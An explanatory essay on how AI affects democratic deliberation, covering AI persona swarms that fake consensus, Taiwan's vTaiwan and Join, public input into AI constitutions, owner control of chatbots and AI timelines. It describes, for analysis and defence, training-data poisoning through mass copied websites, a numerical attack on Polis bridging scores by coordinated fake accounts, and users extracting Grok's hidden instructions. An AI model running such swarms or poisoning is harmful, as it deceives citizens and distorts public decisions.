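Coordinated accounts fabricate consensus when they make it falsely appear that many independent people agree. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) warns that AI could make this appearance much more convincing. Older networks of fake accounts repeated the same messages, so platforms could look for copies. In a "swarm", AI agents would keep separate identities and memories, vary what they wrote, respond to real people and adjust to what worked, with little human supervision.

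A swarm of AI personas would undermine the independence that makes crowds wise. A hundred personas run by one operator provide at most one person's judgement, but readers may mistake them for a hundred independent people. People who believe the personas may then repeat their message, which makes the agreement partly genuine and its origin harder to trace. The operator could even imitate bridging by giving the personas opposing politics and having them all approve of the same proposal.

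Schroeder and colleagues also describe an attack on AI systems themselves. Operators could fill the web with invented articles and discussions so that developers would collect them as training data. An assistant trained on this material might then repeat the fabricated view to people who had never seen the originals.

Some of this has happened already, and the table separates it from the predictions.

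| Part of the warning | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fake accounts try to influence voters | Documented. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout |
| Campaigns and covert operations use AI | Documented for deepfakes in the 2024 elections in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States; reported by 2026 for two-way text conversations |
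| Propagandists write for AI systems | Probable. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit, which suggests that it is aimed at the software that collects training data |
| Thousands of AI personas coordinate themselves and shift public opinion | Forecast |
| Voters lose trust in elections and accept emergency rule | Forecast, and it depends on many other things going wrong |

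*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes simple botnets and AI personas that humans direct from true swarms, whose agents adapt and pursue a shared goal with some autonomy. News reports may blur these differences. One person using a chatbot to run fifty accounts is not running a swarm in this sense, but could still overwhelm a small town's public consultation.

A survey can help distinguish fabricated consensus from persuasion if it asks people both what they think and what share of others they believe agree with them. If opposition to a bypass stays at 40% but people's average estimate of it rises from 40% to 65%, something has distorted their view of what others think. The cause might be a swarm, a noisy minority or one-sided news coverage, so the result is a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack.

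### Why open consultations are exposed

Anyone can join an open consultation, and its organiser usually counts each account or comment as a different person. If 1,000 real people split 600 to 400 in favour of a plan, 201 fake opponents are enough to reverse the result. Officials could once recognise an organised campaign by its identical letters, but a language model can word each letter differently.

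Bridging can make the problem worse, because a rule designed to protect small groups also protects fake ones. In the Polis conversation where 80% of a group of 800 and 70% of a group of 200 supported a statement, the statement's bridging score was 0.56. Suppose 100 fake accounts all reject it and vote so similarly that the software puts them in a group of their own. Overall support falls only from 78% to 71%, but the bridging score is multiplied by the new group's estimated support, (0 + 1)/(100 + 2), and drops to about 0.005.

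Other rules limit the damage or make the attack slower. Under the method of Fish and colleagues, 250 fake participants among 1,250 could capture one of the five statements but could not block the other four. Community Notes requires approval from raters with opposing viewpoints, so an attacker would first have to build rating histories on both sides.

Platforms for AI representatives can't exclude participants just for being automated, so they need to check that each agent represents a real person and that nobody has more than one.

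### Comparing the defences

Proof of personhood is a credential showing that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account on the same service. An issuer checks each person once, for example through a government document, an iris scan or a meeting. Cryptography can then let people prove they hold a credential without showing which one, while still letting the service reject anyone who tries to register twice. People can still sell or lend their credentials, or paste in text an AI writes for them.

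Attackers can't volunteer under random selection, because the organiser chooses whom to invite. Detection software looks for accounts whose timing, wording or contacts are too similar to be a coincidence. Provenance records are signed data showing where a picture or document came from and how it has changed.

| Defence | Main cost | Privacy | Who may be excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of personhood | Setting up issuers and replacing lost credentials | Issuers handle sensitive data, though good designs hide it from the services people use | People without documents, or who refuse a scan |
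| Random selection | Recruiting and paying people every time | The organiser knows who takes part | Everyone not drawn, and people missing from the register or too busy to accept |
| Detection of coordination | Constant updates as attackers adapt | Platforms have to monitor everybody's behaviour | Real campaigners who act together |
| Provenance records | Support from makers of cameras, software and websites | A record may identify the author | Anonymous sources and people with older equipment |

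Detection requires nothing of users, but even accurate software can flag more real accounts than fake ones when fakes are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are fake, and the software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the real ones. It flags 900 fake accounts and 1,980 real ones, so more than two thirds of the flagged accounts are real. Removing them all would silence the kind of grassroots campaign that a consultation should include. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting users choose whether to see warning labels or hide suspicious posts, which does less harm than removal when the software is wrong.

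They also doubt that platforms will act voluntarily, since fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue. They want compulsory monitoring with public audits, but warn that governments could use such rules against platforms they dislike.

Provenance records are more useful for checking evidence than for counting opinions, because one operator could sign a thousand comments. They could also help developers to recognise when hundreds of websites are copying one publisher, and to give those copies less weight in training.

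Random selection is the strongest of the four for measuring public opinion, provided the organiser draws names from a reliable register. An online panel is less safe because its members may let AI write their answers, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected their online workers had done. Random selection can't undo persuasion that reached people before they were invited, so participants still need balanced evidence and time to question it.

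A city could collect arguments on an open platform and survey a random sample to measure how many people support them. Fake participants could still submit arguments, which people can judge on their merits, but they could not affect the measured level of support. If open votes have to count, requiring proof of personhood is probably worth the drawbacks, with an alternative for people who lack documents, such as registering at a library.

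Before publishing a result, organisers can also test how easily fake participants could change it, by adding simulated ones to a copy of the data and finding the smallest number that alters the outcome. If a few dozen are enough, and nobody has checked that the real dataset's participants are genuine, organisers should not present the result as the public's view.

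## Turning a result into a decision, and who controls the system

Even if every participant is real and the summary is fair, a deliberation changes nothing unless someone with authority acts on it. Taiwan has tried for more than ten years to connect online deliberation to lawmaking. Its experience suggests that the software matters less than whether officials want the result, or at least have to respond to it.

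### What vTaiwan achieved

In 2014 activists occupied government buildings in Taiwan for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. The government then invited some of them to create a better way of consulting the public. A community of volunteer programmers called g0v built vTaiwan, which combined voting on Polis with face-to-face meetings.

MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) describes the system's best-known case, the regulation of Uber. Participants soon split into two camps, with about twice as many against Uber as for it. To win votes from the other side, they began writing statements about shared concerns such as passenger safety and insurance. Seven statements gained almost universal approval. Audrey Tang took these into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted rules along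 similar lines.

In 2016 about 450 people used vTaiwan to settle a four-year argument about selling alcohol online. They agreed that buyers should pay by credit card and collect their orders from convenience stores, which would make it hard for children to buy alcohol. The government put this into a bill within weeks. Then a new administration took office and withdrew every bill awaiting approval, and this one never became law.

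By August 2018 vTaiwan had handled 26 issues, and according to its website 80% had led to "decisive government action". That figure is weak evidence of how the method would do on harder questions, because the government mostly used vTaiwan for the digital economy, where officials often wanted help with a new problem. C.L. Kao, one of g0v's founders, argued that vTaiwan should have tried pensions and labour law, which matter to far more people.

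### Why people stopped using it

Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, which Tang co-wrote, later put the total at 28 issues, only two more than the earlier count. It attributes the decline to the COVID-19 pandemic, the heavy demands on volunteers, the narrow range of subjects and the government having no duty to respond. But the pandemic can't have started the decline. Noveck's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* quotes Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, as saying that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018. Hsu blamed the lack of a duty to respond, which let legislators ignore the recommendations. Madrid's online platform had a similar problem. Residents submitted 28,000 proposals from 2015 onwards, and only one became policy.

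vTaiwan still exists, but without direct government support. According to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*, five to seven active volunteers run it and about 50 people attend each event.

Taiwan's government also runs its own petition site, Join, which has lasted better. If a proposal gets 5,000 supporters, the relevant agencies have to discuss it and give a reasoned response. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation* describes a group of businesswomen who wanted Taiwan to lift its ban on menstrual cups. They gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks, and the authorities approved the proposal in March 2017. *Plurality* reports that about half the population has used Join.

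The duty to respond probably helped, because it gives people a reason to take part even when they expect a refusal. But Join also covers a wider range of subjects, is easier to use and has civil servants to run it, so the comparison with vTaiwan can't show how much the duty contributed.

### The 2024 assembly and the law on scam advertisements

A more recent case has a measurable outcome. In March 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which Tang then led, held an online assembly on how large platforms should use AI to keep information reliable. It sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers and got 1,760 valid replies. The organisers then chose a sample of respondents that matched the population by age, gender and region. The 447 participants met in 44 groups on a Stanford platform that managed speaking time automatically.

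Tang has since described the assembly as the origin of Taiwan's law against fraudulent advertisements, many of which used deepfakes of famous people. In this account, participants wanted platforms to pay for the full losses caused by scams, and the government to slow down connections to videos on platforms that did not cooperate. Tang says more than 85% supported the package, and it became law as a result.

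The official record supports a weaker claim. *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports 85.5% support for large fines on platforms that misuse AI, but no vote on paying victims' losses, slowing connections or a package of measures. The ministry wrote only that the event would "correspond to" a fraud bill the cabinet had recently proposed. Taiwan's Ministry of Justice dates the government's anti-fraud strategy to July 2022, and the cabinet approved the bill on 9 May 2024, less than seven weeks after the assembly. The assembly may have strengthened the bill or made it easier to pass, but the government was already working on fraud.

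The law itself seems to have worked. It took effect in July 2024, and Taipei Times (2025) reports that it requires platforms to make advertisers use their real names, remove fraudulent advertisements within a set period and publish transparency reports. In 2025 the government fined Meta a total of NT$16 million (about US$533,000) for not disclosing who had paid for advertisements. *United Against Fraud* (2026), from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports that the ministry's scans found an average of about 670 advertisements a week impersonating someone in June 2026, compared with 38,139 in the worst week of 2024. Comparing an average with a peak exaggerates the improvement, and scans miss well-disguised advertisements, but neither easily explains a fall of 98%.

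The assembly was also less representative than you would expect from its random invitations. Fewer than 1% of the people invited gave a valid reply, and about 88% of participants had a college degree or higher. Still, the participants did not just approve the organisers' proposals. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 percentage points during the afternoon, to 55.6%.

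Speed also had a downside. Taipei Times (2024) reports that the legislature passed the new anti-fraud laws in two months "without much debate". vTaiwan's coordinator, Peter Cui, told People Powered that human rights got little attention while legislators were considering the law. Volunteers held their own discussion of the law that December, after it had passed. They then submitted a proposal on Join that reached the threshold requiring an official response, which gave them a second chance to be heard.

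### Public input into AI models

AI companies have also asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose and vote on the contents of a "constitution", a set of written principles that a developer uses to train a model. The researchers then trained a model on the resulting constitution. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles.

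The experiment had little effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it published an entirely new constitution. Landemore objects that a small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and some outside experts but not from the tens of millions of people who use Claude. In 2025 Anthropic did ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for, but they could not vote on the principles.

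In 2023, OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to test ways of consulting the public through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. One team worked with vTaiwan. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks the outcome fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could do. OpenAI went further in 2025 with a project it called collective alignment. It asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge model answers to contested questions, and compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI then revised some passages, but declined or postponed other changes that participants had favoured.

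In all these exercises the company chose the questions and the participants, and made the final decision. *Democratic AI is Possible* proposes a scale of "democracy levels" for evaluating such efforts. They can also be judged by what the company would have to do if the public wanted something that cost it money. So far, companies have not been obliged to do anything in that case.

Landemore wants the companies to use their own chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people, because no government can reach so many so quickly. She also sees a serious danger in this. The Economist compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person surveyed. Some models were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey. If such models summarised the world's opinions, the result might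 represent "one narrow cultural corner".

She therefore proposes three stages. Chatbots would collect views and produce a draft within months, reporting each region's views separately. People would then discuss and correct the draft in live online groups with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, which could replace the text entirely. This is better than a single consultation, but everyone in the later stages would still start from the chatbots' draft. Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. They did, but it often took more than a century. A quicker safeguard would be to have people in several countries check the chatbots' draft against a random sample of the original answers.

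### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said development of the most advanced AI should slow down. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that agreement between companies is not enough, because each company and each government fears that others will race ahead. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

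Their argument depends on the race resembling a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to the plan, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Every hunter prefers the stag and takes the hare only after losing confidence in the others. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this for two competing developers.

| Value to one developer | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
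|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better when p is above two thirds, so a developer that trusts its rival that much will slow down without anybody forcing it to.

Landemore and Tang think trust requires both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. But the companies would hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government might not believe the findings. An assembly that belonged to no company or country might be more credible.

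The argument changes if winning alone is worth more than a shared slowdown. If the 3 in the table were a 5, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and trust would not help. Some leaders seem to see it this way. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". In that case, being a credible witness would not be enough for an assembly, though it might persuade leaders that racing is riskier than they think.

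Randomly chosen citizens can't inspect a data centre. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, which doesn't ordinarily require diagnosing an urgent technical incident. An assembly could set the limit on a risk that evaluators measure.

Somebody would still have to obey the limit. In the five American polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, yet the administration rejected a slowdown. Democracy Without Borders describes an earlier proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to give citizens formal power, though only over OpenAI. A worldwide citizens' assembly would have joined the company's board or replaced its appointed members.

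### What the owner of a shared adviser can change

Whoever runs a shared adviser can influence a public decision without taking part in it. The owner writes the system instructions, which the software adds to every conversation and users normally don't see. Changing them takes minutes and affects everybody at once. The owner also chooses the training data and the answers that training rewards. Changing these takes longer but leaves no text for outsiders to read. The owner also decides who gets access, at what price and on which subjects, and holds the conversations, from which a government or a campaign could learn what worries people before they say so publicly. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) adds that users who object can't take their history to a competitor.

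xAI, the company behind Grok, has provided several public examples. In February 2025 users got Grok to reveal its instructions and found that they told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the line. That May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed the instructions without permission, and it began publishing them.

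In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. Grok was soon posting antisemitic messages, and outsiders could see what had changed because the instructions were now public. The same month, Grok answered that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer "idiotic" and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates.

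Outsiders noticed these changes because they were crude or because Musk announced them. A slight slant would be much harder to spot. Suppose a model recommends a particular side's policy in 50% of relevant answers, and an update raises this to 53%. No user could notice the difference. To have a good chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 4,400 answers from before the update and another 4,400 from after it. They would therefore have to ask a fixed set of questions regularly, through the public app, before they had any reason for suspicion. Publishing the model's instructions helps, but doesn't reveal a slant that comes from training.

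### Petitions that cost almost nothing

AI can also affect decisions through procedures that let citizens propose laws. In many places, a proposal goes to a public vote if enough people sign a petition for it. David Altman, a political scientist in Chile, has long argued that such procedures are a "safety valve" for problems that politicians ignore, but in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) he warns that AI could turn them into a cause of instability.

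He argues that the old difficulties were useful. To get a proposal onto the ballot, campaigners had to find lawyers, recruit volunteers and persuade strangers to sign. This took years, during which opponents could reply and supporters could change their minds. The effort also built organisations that outlived the campaign. AI can draft the law, find likely supporters and write each of them a personal message. Proposals could then reach the ballot faster and more often, after much less discussion.

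Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where a secretly funded AI system drafts a law for mass deportations, organises the signature drive and floods the internet with invented supporters. The law passes with 58% of the vote. Every signature and vote could be genuine, but the public would hardly have deliberated.

The scenario is fictional, and some of the evidence around it is thin. Altman sees similar dynamics in the 2016 Brexit referendum, but that vote came years before generative AI was widely available. Part of the mechanism does have experimental support, since Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that conversations with AI made people considerably more likely to sign real petitions.

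One reply is that the difficulty of making a proposal filtered out people without money, lawyers or spare time, rather than bad proposals. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook in which one chapter argues that public debate favours people who already know the right vocabulary, and that AI could help others turn their everyday experience into clear arguments. A vTaiwan participant told the organisers that AI had helped her in this way. The women who campaigned for menstrual cups needed only two weeks, and it is hard to see what several years of delay would have added.

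Governments can also change what a petition leads to. On Join, a petition with 5,000 supporters gets a reasoned answer, so a flood of easily produced petitions would mostly waste officials' time. The same flood is more dangerous where signatures can force a vote on a binding law. A government could keep signing easy but require a randomly selected assembly to study each proposal and send voters a short report on it. This would restore some of the lost deliberation without campaigners again needing the money to hire lawyers. Altman's remedies include watermarks on AI-generated content, publicly run AI platforms and independent audits of algorithms. Watermarks are probably the weakest of these, because a campaign could use an open model that doesn't add them.

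### Who should run the system

A private company can resist a government that wants flattering answers, but it can't resist its own owner. A state agency answers to voters and has no advertising to sell. Gardels's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* describes Engaged California as an AI-assisted platform, run by a state office, that is asking residents about AI and work. But ministers might be tempted to influence an agency's summaries before an election, and Taiwan's government chose which questions vTaiwan could usefully handle.

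A non-profit or public body outside both would be formally more independent, but its actual independence would depend on who pays for it and whether it could survive a conflict. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him days later, after most of the staff threatened to leave. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes that the public hold governing stakes in powerful AI companies. This would give the public a vote in those companies, but a government that held the stakes on the public's behalf would also profit from companies it was supposed to regulate.

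Competition makes it easier to notice a slant, because people can compare answers. It protects less against mistakes that different models share, and each political side may choose the model it likes. Open models, which anyone can download and run, let a city keep a fixed copy that no company can change, but they still reflect their developers' choices. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model in January 2025, users quickly found that it avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Because the model was open, Perplexity could retrain it and release a version that answered them.

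| Who runs it | Independence | Accountability | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | From ministers, but not from its owner | Courts, regulators and customers who leave | The owner's politics or the largest source of revenue |
| A state agency | From advertisers, but not from ministers | Parliament, auditors and elections | The governing party |
| A public or non-profit body | From both, if its funding is secure | Its charter and board, which voters may not control | Appointments, funders and the supplier of its model |
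| Several competing systems | Each depends on a different owner | Users and researchers can compare them | Shared errors, or one firm buying the others |
| An open model | Nobody can change a copy that others run | Whoever runs the copy | The original developer's choices, or a hidden change by whoever runs it |

A reasonable arrangement for public decisions would combine several of these. A body with guaranteed funding could run the process using at least two models from different developers, one of them open, and staff could investigate whenever the models' summaries differed. This would cost more than buying one company's service, and it would be excessive for a small consultation, such as one about a playground.

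### Four tests of legitimacy

Even an accurate system needs consent before it influences a decision, both from those who take part and from the wider public. Before an event, vTaiwan asks participants whether AI may use their opinions to generate new ones, and lets them refuse. The decision also affects residents who never took part, so an elected council or parliament should authorise the system for a stated purpose and a limited period, and vote again before renewing it.

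People also need a way to contest what the system does. At one vTaiwan event, AI rewrote participants' comments to remove offensive language. A Chinese word that can mean either an ordinary driver or a person who withdraws money for fraudsters became "basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused local participants. vTaiwan has people check the output and lets participants vote on whether AI summaries describe their views correctly. A larger system would need somebody independent of the operator to rule on complaints before the decision is made. Organisers could test whether this works by recording how many complaints led to a correction before the decision.

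The duty to respond should require officials to answer every main recommendation by a deadline and give their reasons. Officials should also publish their existing plans before the deliberation begins, because a government can have a high acceptance rate without giving the public any influence if it accepts only what it already intended to do. If Taiwan's cabinet had published its draft fraud bill before the assembly met, anyone could now compare it with the later version and see what the participants changed.

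Finally, somebody outside the operator must be able to switch the system off, and the public body must be able to manage without it. A legal right to stop is of little use if no staff remember how to run a consultation by hand. A city could test this by running one consultation a year without AI and comparing the time, cost and result. It should also keep all original contributions in a format that other software can read, so that it can leave a supplier without losing what residents said.

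## Whether society could improve its reasoning in time

Society may not get a second attempt at decisions about very dangerous technologies, which could include advanced AI, in the way that a city can repeat a consultation on parking it has mishandled. Most researchers who worry about advanced AI focus on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* suggests that making society much better at reasoning and coordination might deserve even higher priority. A sufficiently competent society could delay building the most dangerous systems until it knew how to make them safe.

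### The argument for societal uplift

The essay's argument has three premises:

1. Almost nobody wants to destroy civilisation. If people do it anyway, it will be because they failed to understand what they were doing, to coordinate with each other or to steer their institutions.
2. Above some level of collective competence, a society can avoid nearly all catastrophes of its own making.
3. As AI becomes more capable, and therefore more dangerous, it will also make very large improvements in reasoning and coordination possible.

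The first premise is mostly convincing, but the essay mentions an exception. Some people would accept a serious risk from AI if it might bring medical advances in time to save them or their families. They may fully understand the danger, in which case their disagreement with others is about values, and better information won't settle it. One reader added that a society could reason and coordinate well and still not discover a danger in time. The author agreed that the premise leaves out such cases.

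The second premise was originally that a society might remove these risks permanently. Another reader doubted this because new problems will keep appearing. The author agreed that the realistic goal is a tipping point beyond which a society can keep solving problems as they come up.

In the long run, a society's survival depends more on whether it keeps reducing its risk of destroying itself than on how high that risk is at the start. In a hypothetical example, a society with a 1% risk in each decade has a 90% chance of lasting a century, but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the risk instead starts at 5% and halves every decade, the society has about a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely.

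The third premise has the least evidence behind it. In the trials of AI mediators and facilitators, small groups spent minutes or hours on questions that others had chosen. Nobody has shown that AI can help rival governments trust each other. The author replies that society could get a lot more out of the models it already has. This is probably true, but we don't know whether the gain would be large enough.

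### The internet, factions and dictatorship

People once expected the internet to improve society's reasoning too. One reader of the essay imagined hearing about both the internet and today's language models in 1980, and thought the internet would have seemed more helpful for making sensible decisions. Another reader, who went online in the early 1990s, remembered the internet as surprisingly cooperative until companies began optimising for engagement.

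The author expects language models to make things both better and worse by default, but sees some advantages over the internet. The head of an AI company is more likely to worry about causing extinction than the head of a social media company is to worry about harming society. Only a few companies control the most capable AI, which may make it easier to steer. Much of the benefit could come from helping a few powerful people make better decisions.

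Slowing AI development has some support, since the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for it. Making AI easy to steer towards the public good also carries a danger, because its owners could then easily steer it towards other ends.

Better tools might also produce a few well-organised factions, each peaceful and mostly accurate internally, yet wrong about something crucial and hostile to the others. This seems plausible, because a party or a country has more reason to pay for tools that help its own side than for tools that help both sides. Tools that work between groups would reduce the danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, describes AI negotiators that could learn both sides' secrets, propose a deal and then forget everything else. They could help rivals who would both gain from an agreement, but not if one was determined to dominate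 the other.

The necessary level of competence could also be unacceptably high. One reader feared that people would have to coordinate like social insects, with individuals as little more than drones. The author thinks this is unlikely, because a society has to prevent only a limited number of things. Much depends on who could cause a catastrophe. Governments can watch large data centres if causing one requires such a facility, but they would have to watch everybody if anyone could do it at home.

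Perhaps the most serious difficulty, raised in the essay's own footnote, is that the easiest way to make a society coherent is to put a dictator or a misaligned AI in charge. Agreement and decisiveness are therefore poor measures of success. A better measure would be whether people who lose an argument can still reopen it, and whether voters can still remove those who won. The essay calls for governments strong enough to stop dangerous misuse, and for much stronger democratic oversight of them.

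### How much time there is

The essay accepts that the strategy fails if AI advances too quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

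Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, in even their most aggressive forecast, the chance of this had been less than 4%.

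A surprise that large should reduce confidence in the model as well as bring the date forward. METR's estimate is also uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The forecasters have also changed their view of the pace quickly before. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their earlier "AI 2027" scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. By November, the acceleration due to AI appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario. However, the new forecast does not depend on a single model. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

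Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The dispute is mainly about a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software and the improved AI repeats the process, without more computing power or new data. Erdil puts the chance of a large explosion of this kind within three years at 10–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the November forecast, puts it above 50%.

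The two dates are for different events, so the two men disagree less than the gap suggests. AI could match the best AI researchers years before it could do every job. Even Erdil's estimate gives roughly a one-in-six chance that the change comes within three years, and both men agree that society needs a plan.

| | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Full automation around 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Time left from December 2026 | At most about a year | About 13 years |
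| What could be ready | Existing AI tools for a few officials and company leaders; a one-off citizens' assembly; an emergency agreement | Long trials; new public bodies with secure funding; laws that require officials to respond; treaties |
| What would probably be missing | Public trust, tested safeguards and most new institutions | Anything that governments kept postponing |

Taiwan held its assembly and passed its fraud laws in a matter of months, but its effort to make deliberation a regular part of lawmaking is still unfinished.

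The uplift essay gives a partial answer to the shortage of time. Tools that everyone needs could run on existing models. Tasks that may need stronger models, such as international negotiation or oversight of AI companies, involve relatively few people, so those tools would not have to spread far. But the essay also lists international coordination as an area where adoption could be especially difficult.

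Progress in AI laboratories takes time to change society. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. This delay could give society more time to improve its reasoning than the forecasts for 2027 suggest. But tools for better public decisions would also take time to spread, and may spread more slowly than tools that make money.

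### Building decision tools early

Forethought's argument for starting now depends on technology speeding up while human thinking and political institutions don't. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. People would not think ten times faster, and elections and treaty negotiations would still follow their old timetables. Making decisions during that decade would be like living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

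Leaving all these problems to a future superintelligent AI would miss opportunities that disappear early, even if people manage to align it and it can solve the problems better than anything built today. Forethought accepts that some work can wait, such as research that future AI will do much faster. But an AI-assisted seizure of power could happen before anyone has an AI able to prevent it, and asking a later AI to restore the balance won't help if the people who seized power control it.

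Agreements to share power are also easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. Suppose two countries each have some chance of gaining complete control through AI. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting wealth and power to a 20% chance of all of it, because even a small share would be enormous. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

Some tools built now may not be useful later, since a model from 2026 may be obsolete within a year. The more lasting work is whatever AI can't speed up much, such as changing the rules on what software officials may use, training those officials, and building a record of how reliable AI's advice is. Forethought notes that civil servants in sensitive areas often can't use the best publicly available models.

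Trust may also get harder to earn. If people learn that AI can argue persuasively for anything, they may sensibly become suspicious of all its arguments, including good ones. An adviser with years of checked predictions would have an advantage that a cleverer newcomer would lack.

Some people hope that better coordination will arrive before more dangerous AI does, without much planning. *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion...?* describes a possible period in which AI is very good at collecting information and sending it to people who need it, but not yet good at inventing dangerous new things. For example, software could record how one programmer fixed a bug and show the fix to the next person who ran into it. If this happened across society, it could produce a "coordination explosion", a rapid improvement in people's ability to act on what others know.

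The essay also describes the opposite, a "coordination implosion", in which unreliable AI mostly produces spam. It also predicts resistance to AI coordination systems, because they work better when they monitor people more closely. A commenter thought coordination problems would probably be the last to be solved, since people have worked on them for so long.

So far, events fit the commenter's view better than the hope. If METR's estimate is right, AI is already speeding up AI research considerably, while its benefits for group decisions have been shown mostly in small experiments. One explanation is that a company can use a better research tool immediately, whereas a coordination tool works only if many people, some of them rivals, adopt it together. A coordination explosion would therefore probably require deliberate investment.

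### When institutions stop needing people

A reader discussing the uplift essay observed that existing institutions behave much better than we should expect from an AI with the same power. The US Federal Reserve, for example, largely stays within the law as it pursues stable prices and high employment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a less reassuring explanation. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions could not function without them.

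People supply most of the labour, pay the taxes and staff the police and army. About 60% of US national income goes to pay for work. A government that wants revenue therefore has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them productive, and one that gives cruel orders may find that soldiers refuse to carry them out. AI could weaken these ties step by step:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because those that don't become uncompetitive. States do the same to keep up with their rivals.
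2. Governments get more of their revenue from AI profits and less from people's work, so they lose a reason to invest in people.
3. AI takes over more of the administration and the security forces, so officials need less cooperation from the public.
4. Those who gain from the change use their money and influence to weaken the remaining rules against it.

The economy and the state could drift away from what most people want even if no AI disobeyed. Meanwhile, one system could collect taxes accurately and another could run a warehouse exactly as its owner wished, so alignment in the usual sense would not prevent the drift.

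The closest existing comparison is with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes and are often less responsive to their citizens. Norway offers some hope, because it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that people build beforehand may therefore survive a change in where the government's money comes from.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to give everyone an income, would make people depend on the state just when it stopped depending on them.

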